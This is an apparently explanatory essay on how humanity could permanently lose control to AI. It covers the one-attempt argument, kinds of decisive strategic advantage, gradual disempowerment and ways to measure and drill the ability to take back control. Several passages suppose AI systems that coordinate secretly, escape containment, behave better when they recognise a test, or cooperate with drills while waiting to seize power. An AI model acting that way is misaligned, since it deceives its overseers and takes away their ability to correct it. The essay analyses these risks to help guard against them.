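Neither definition requires anyone to die. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and irreversible collapse in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Disempowered people may live in comfort, but they have lost their influence over civilisation's long-term course. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence.

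Suppose an AI-assisted attack wrecks the world's power grids, half of humanity dies, and the survivors take 300 years to rebuild. The attack is catastrophic, and irreversible for everyone who died or lived through those centuries, but civilisation recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technology, as long as people regain the capacity for a viable future.

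Estimating existential risk from loss of control therefore means multiplying the chance that people lose control by the chance that they then never get it back. If the first is 10% and the second is 30%, the existential risk is 3%. The company heads' estimates of catastrophic harm quoted earlier, which run from 10% to 25%, don't separate these two chances.

### The argument that there is only one attempt

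Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that people will get only one attempt at aligning an AI system far more intelligent than they are. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents the case to general readers. An older list by Yudkowsky on the website of MIRI calls this attempt the "first critical try". The argument has four steps:

1. At some point, developers will run an AI system that is capable of killing everyone.
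2. If that system is misaligned, it will do so, and nobody will survive to correct the mistake.
3. Developers must therefore work out their alignment methods on weaker systems, which can't kill everyone.
4. Those methods then have to work the first time on the dangerous system, which differs from the weaker ones in ways that nobody could test safely.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide information, and he thinks researchers with unlimited retries would find working methods within a hundred years. But he doubts researchers can learn enough in advance. Some problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its developers, appear only once a system is capable of them. If we know nothing else about the order of the problems, he suggests guessing that this one comes in the middle, with about half still to come. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would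 have to foresee all of them, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work on a stronger system.

Yudkowsky restated the argument on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had built in a way to correct mistakes from Earth, but this mistake disabled it. The last of the five questions for sorting failures, whether the means of restoration survive, is meant to identify cases like this one.

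His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that the step from a testable AI system to a superintelligent one is much larger than the step from a test chamber to space, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

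These examples show that careful engineers can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded.

### When having one attempt is dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because someone who wrongly believed it was free of deadly poison could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the chance of poison is so small. We couldn't learn from an existential catastrophe either, but that matters only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely. We can use the irreversibility of a failure to decide how strictly to limit its probability, but we need other evidence to judge whether a system exceeds that limit.

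People can also learn from lesser failures, for example by catching an AI system that tries and fails to take over. They sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about a first critical try is really a worry that no safe setting is similar enough for AI, and this separate claim needs its own evidence.

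He adds that success may not depend on skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly planning to seize power. This kind of training may never produce such plans, in which case the release was safe however careless the developer was. A good outcome would then be weak evidence that the developer knew how to prevent a bad one, and would not justify accepting another 10% risk with the next model.

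AI systems may also become able to take over gradually. Carlsmith suggests that developers might build a series of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried. How much warning people get would then depend on when a misaligned system acts. If such systems try as soon as they have a 10% chance of success, nine attempts in ten will fail, and people can learn from those failures. Only one attempt in ten will fail if the systems wait until they have a 90% chance.

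### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower all humans if they tried. Once systems have this advantage, people's safety depends on what those systems choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many systems would have to act and whether they would have to act together.

| Kind | What a takeover requires | How people could still prevent or correct it |
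|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system tries | Keep everyone else strong enough that no single system can succeed |
| Coordination | Several systems try together | Stop them from coordinating, or rely less on AI systems to restrain one another |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power separately within a short period | Contain the first ones before others act |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case in turn |

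Carlsmith generally counts copies of a model as one system if they work towards the same goals. A million such copies could therefore have a unilateral advantage even if no copy could do much alone.

Carlsmith thinks a unilateral advantage can be avoided if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving. A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, because the best defence against one powerful AI system may be another. A company might need a superintelligent system to protect its network from a superintelligent hacker, and a government might need an AI-run army to resist another one. If all these systems worked together, their owners might have no way left to stop them. Preventing secret communication between the systems would help, but Carlsmith doubts that this would work for highly superintelligent ones.

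It would not help against a correlation advantage, which requires no communication. Here the outcome depends on how quickly people contain each escaped system. Suppose that systems escape independently, once a month on average, and that humanity could never recover if five were uncontained at the same time. Suppose also that containment times follow an exponential distribution, as repair times do in the disk-array model. The same method then gives the mean time until people lose control for good.

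| Average time to contain one system | Mean time to permanent loss of control |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 year |
| 1 month | 7.4 years |
| About a week (a quarter of a month) | 700 years |

The numbers are invented, but as with the disk array, faster repair makes a permanent loss much less likely. The calculation no longer holds if the escapes have a common cause. Carlsmith mentions wars and natural disasters, which could make seizing power more attractive to many systems at once. One visible escape could also prompt others, perhaps because the remaining systems expect a share of the gains, or expect their own chances to worsen if people recapture the first. Five systems could then escape in a day, and an average containment time of a week would be too long.

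### Whether earlier systems count as earlier attempts

A 2025 review in Lawfare calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Critics of the one-attempt argument focus on the last question and point out that fairly general AI systems already exist but are too weak to disempower humanity. They argue that if abilities keep growing gradually, developers will have aligned many such systems before they build a dangerous one, which would be better described as the last attempt than the first.

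Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, said the problem belongs at that end if developers only need to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, and that he expects them to solve it in that case. A critic replied in late 2025 that even a problem this easy could be fatal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and it allegedly ran into a wall. An engineer who had to build such a vehicle in 1765, and would die if the design was wrong, could have known everything about pumps and still left out the brakes.

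The reply is right that an easy problem can kill someone who gets only one attempt at it, but it assumes a leap from harmless pumps straight to a deadly vehicle. Cugnot's vehicle moved at about walking pace, so its builder could discover the missing brakes and survive. AI developers who increase a system's abilities and permissions in small enough steps may discover their own omissions in the same way. However, the comparison also understates the difficulty of making AI safe, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a vehicle cannot do.

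Researchers are training small models to be misaligned and then testing whether alignment methods fix them. Hubinger calls these models "a testing ground for iteration", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Researchers can fail repeatedly with them without doing much harm. It is unclear whether a method that fixes a deliberately misaligned small model would also fix a superintelligent one that became misaligned by itself.

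In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, most participants agreed that some attempt would be critical but disagreed about how much developers could learn beforehand. Sam Marks, a safety researcher who had earlier criticised the phrase "first critical try", wrote that each level of AI ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks this chance depends heavily on preparation with weaker systems, which can do alignment research and help strengthen the world's defences. In his view, Yudkowsky has never properly accounted for such preparation, and the two disagree about how much difference it makes.

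A formula shows what they disagree about. Let d be the chance that a new system differs from earlier ones so much that evidence about them no longer applies. Let p be the chance of irreversible failure if the evidence does apply, and q the chance if it doesn't. Then

risk = (1 − d)p + dq

With p = 1%, d = 20% and q = 50%, the risk is 10.8%. If developers test ten times as many systems of the old kind and lower p to 0.1%, the risk falls only to about 10.1%. Optimists think d is small. Yudkowsky thinks d and q are both close to 1, in which case even perfect results from weaker systems would hardly matter. Experiments that measure d directly would be more useful than more of these tests. Researchers could, for example, align a weak model, greatly increase its abilities without any more alignment training, and check whether it still behaves well. They could repeat this only up to the level of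 ability at which a failure becomes dangerous.

A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects several critical attempts because each generation of AI systems will help build the next. If two independent attempts each have a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 56%. The commenter put the overall chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies carry on as they are, mainly because they are racing one another and understand their models poorly. Very realistic testing could make an attempt less like a first try, and monitoring and backup safeguards could make it less critical.

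A failure can become final even if people detect it in time, because they may choose not to correct it. The same commenter hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could expose a failure before it became final. Another participant asked what that would change if the company carried on anyway for fear that a competitor would catch up. In several of the AI Futures Project's simulation exercises, AI systems warned that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the people playing company heads told them to proceed.

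### Losing control without a takeover

Every case so far has involved AI systems that try to seize power. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and she calls this kind of risk decisive. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust one another or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society less weakened by these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

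Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This suggests a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Sienicki and Sienicki seem right that an argument for permanent collapse has to explain both why people would fail to stop the damage and why scattered survivors would never rebuild.

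*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without a final shock or an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replace people in these roles, people may still vote and shop, but doing so will put much less pressure on governments and companies to serve them.

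Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for instance, citizens depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

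They call the loss "effectively irreversible" because the people who would have to restore human influence would by then have lost the wages, votes and capacity for protest they needed to do it. As with the deep space probe, nobody would be in a position to make the repair.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-funded governments with oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, so institutions that people build in time can outlast the economic pressures that first produced them. Norway is only a partial counterexample, though, because it still needs workers and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts of gradual risk and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress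 in AI. A long pause in that progress would give people time to adapt.

### No first failure to record

A survival probability or a mean time to failure requires a specific moment when the system fails. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the date of the blackout could serve as that moment, though the damage that made the blackout fatal came earlier. Gradual disempowerment has no such date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as having no single agent that causes a single defining event.

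Suppose that people can overrule AI systems on every important public decision today, and that the share of decisions they can overrule shrinks by a tenth each year. An analyst who defines failure as falling below 50% will record a time to failure of 6.6 years. With a threshold of 20% the time is 15.3 years, and with 5% it is 28.4 years. The facts are the same in each case, so the metric mostly reflects the analyst's choice of threshold.

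The true point of no return might come earlier than any of these. If people could never rebuild their influence once it fell below 70%, they would enter the absorbing state after 3.4 years, while they could still overrule AI systems on most decisions and before anything dramatic had happened.

A record with no takeovers would be misleading. After ten years without one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 takeovers per year, and the bound falls with each further year without a takeover. Yet over the same ten years, the share of decisions that people could overrule would have fallen to 35%. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this problem for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority. It suggests tracking control over time, as forecasters follow a trend,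 but says that researchers still need a clear definition of what to track.

### Measuring what people could still take back

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking economic measures such as labour's and AI's shares of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the proportion of popular content that people create, for culture, and the complexity of legislation, for politics, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand it.

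Most of these figures are fairly easy to collect, but they measure how much people use AI rather than whether they could stop. A country where AI systems do 80% of the work might be able to replace any of them within a week, while a country that uses AI for only 5% of its work might have it control the power grid and have nobody left who can run the grid by hand. Nobody yet knows where the tipping points lie, a question Kulveit and colleagues raise.

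Evidence about individuals has the same limitation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants and found that some users treated the assistant as an authority, while others apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, for unclear reasons. These findings may be an early warning, but they don't show whether those users could go back to deciding for themselves.

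A more direct substitute for time to failure is the remaining ability to correct, meaning the share of essential functions that people could take back from AI systems, or move to different ones, before the interruption did irreversible harm. Estimating this share means asking, before a loss happens, who could restore what was lost, how quickly and at what cost.

Suppose a country's hospitals give all their routine scans to an AI system and stop training radiologists. They start with 1,000 radiologists, lose 7% of those remaining each year, and would need 600 to read urgent scans if they had to withdraw the system. The number falls below 600 after about seven years. During that time the system might have excellent uptime and make fewer mistakes than the radiologists did, so neither availability nor error rates would reveal the problem. Training replacements takes many years, so the hospitals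 would need to act long before they reached 600.

The ability to take back control from an AI system needs regular testing, just as a refinery's shut-off valve does. An operator could switch the system off for a day, or replace it with a competitor's, and measure how long staff take to restore an acceptable service. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long people can go without the service. If a laboratory needs three weeks to return to manual work but patients can wait only two days for results, it can't safely lose its AI system.

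Separate drills can also overstate how well services would cope with a wider failure. Suppose 20 essential services each need 300 engineers to run without AI, and the country has 1,000 such engineers. Every service would pass its own drill, but only three could switch over at the same time. If all 20 used the same model, one flaw in it could require them all to switch at once.

Operators must repeat the drills, because the ability to correct an AI system can change after release. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) discusses a system that can only give advice. Its power over a user grows as the user stops checking the advice, and the system's own answers affect how quickly that happens. A check at launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding could be out of date a year later.

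Drills also test only people's ability to withdraw a system, not their willingness. A company may be able to switch off an AI system in an hour but refuse because it would lose half its revenue. Actual decisions are better evidence of willingness. A regulator could record each case in which an investigation recommended withdrawing or restricting an AI system, then report how often operators complied and how long they took. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would count as a quick success, but it cost the company little, so the regulator would also need to record the cost of each correction.

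Some researchers doubt that direct control over AI systems is the right thing to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI systems, much as airline passengers can choose where they go without being able to fly the plane. On this view, a city that can no longer switch off its traffic system has lost little if residents can still change where the traffic goes. But if the system stops responding to residents, they will need to be able to switch it off.

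Combining all this into a single number would be difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them, but they caution that neither quantity has an agreed unit. A less elegant but more useful measure would be a list of essential functions, with the time needed to take each one back and the date of the last successful drill. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, it would be prudent to respond to a steady decline well before the list looks alarming.

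Such a list would give little protection against a sudden takeover. A misaligned system with a unilateral advantage could cooperate with every drill, hand back each function on request, and act only once it expected that no one could stop it.
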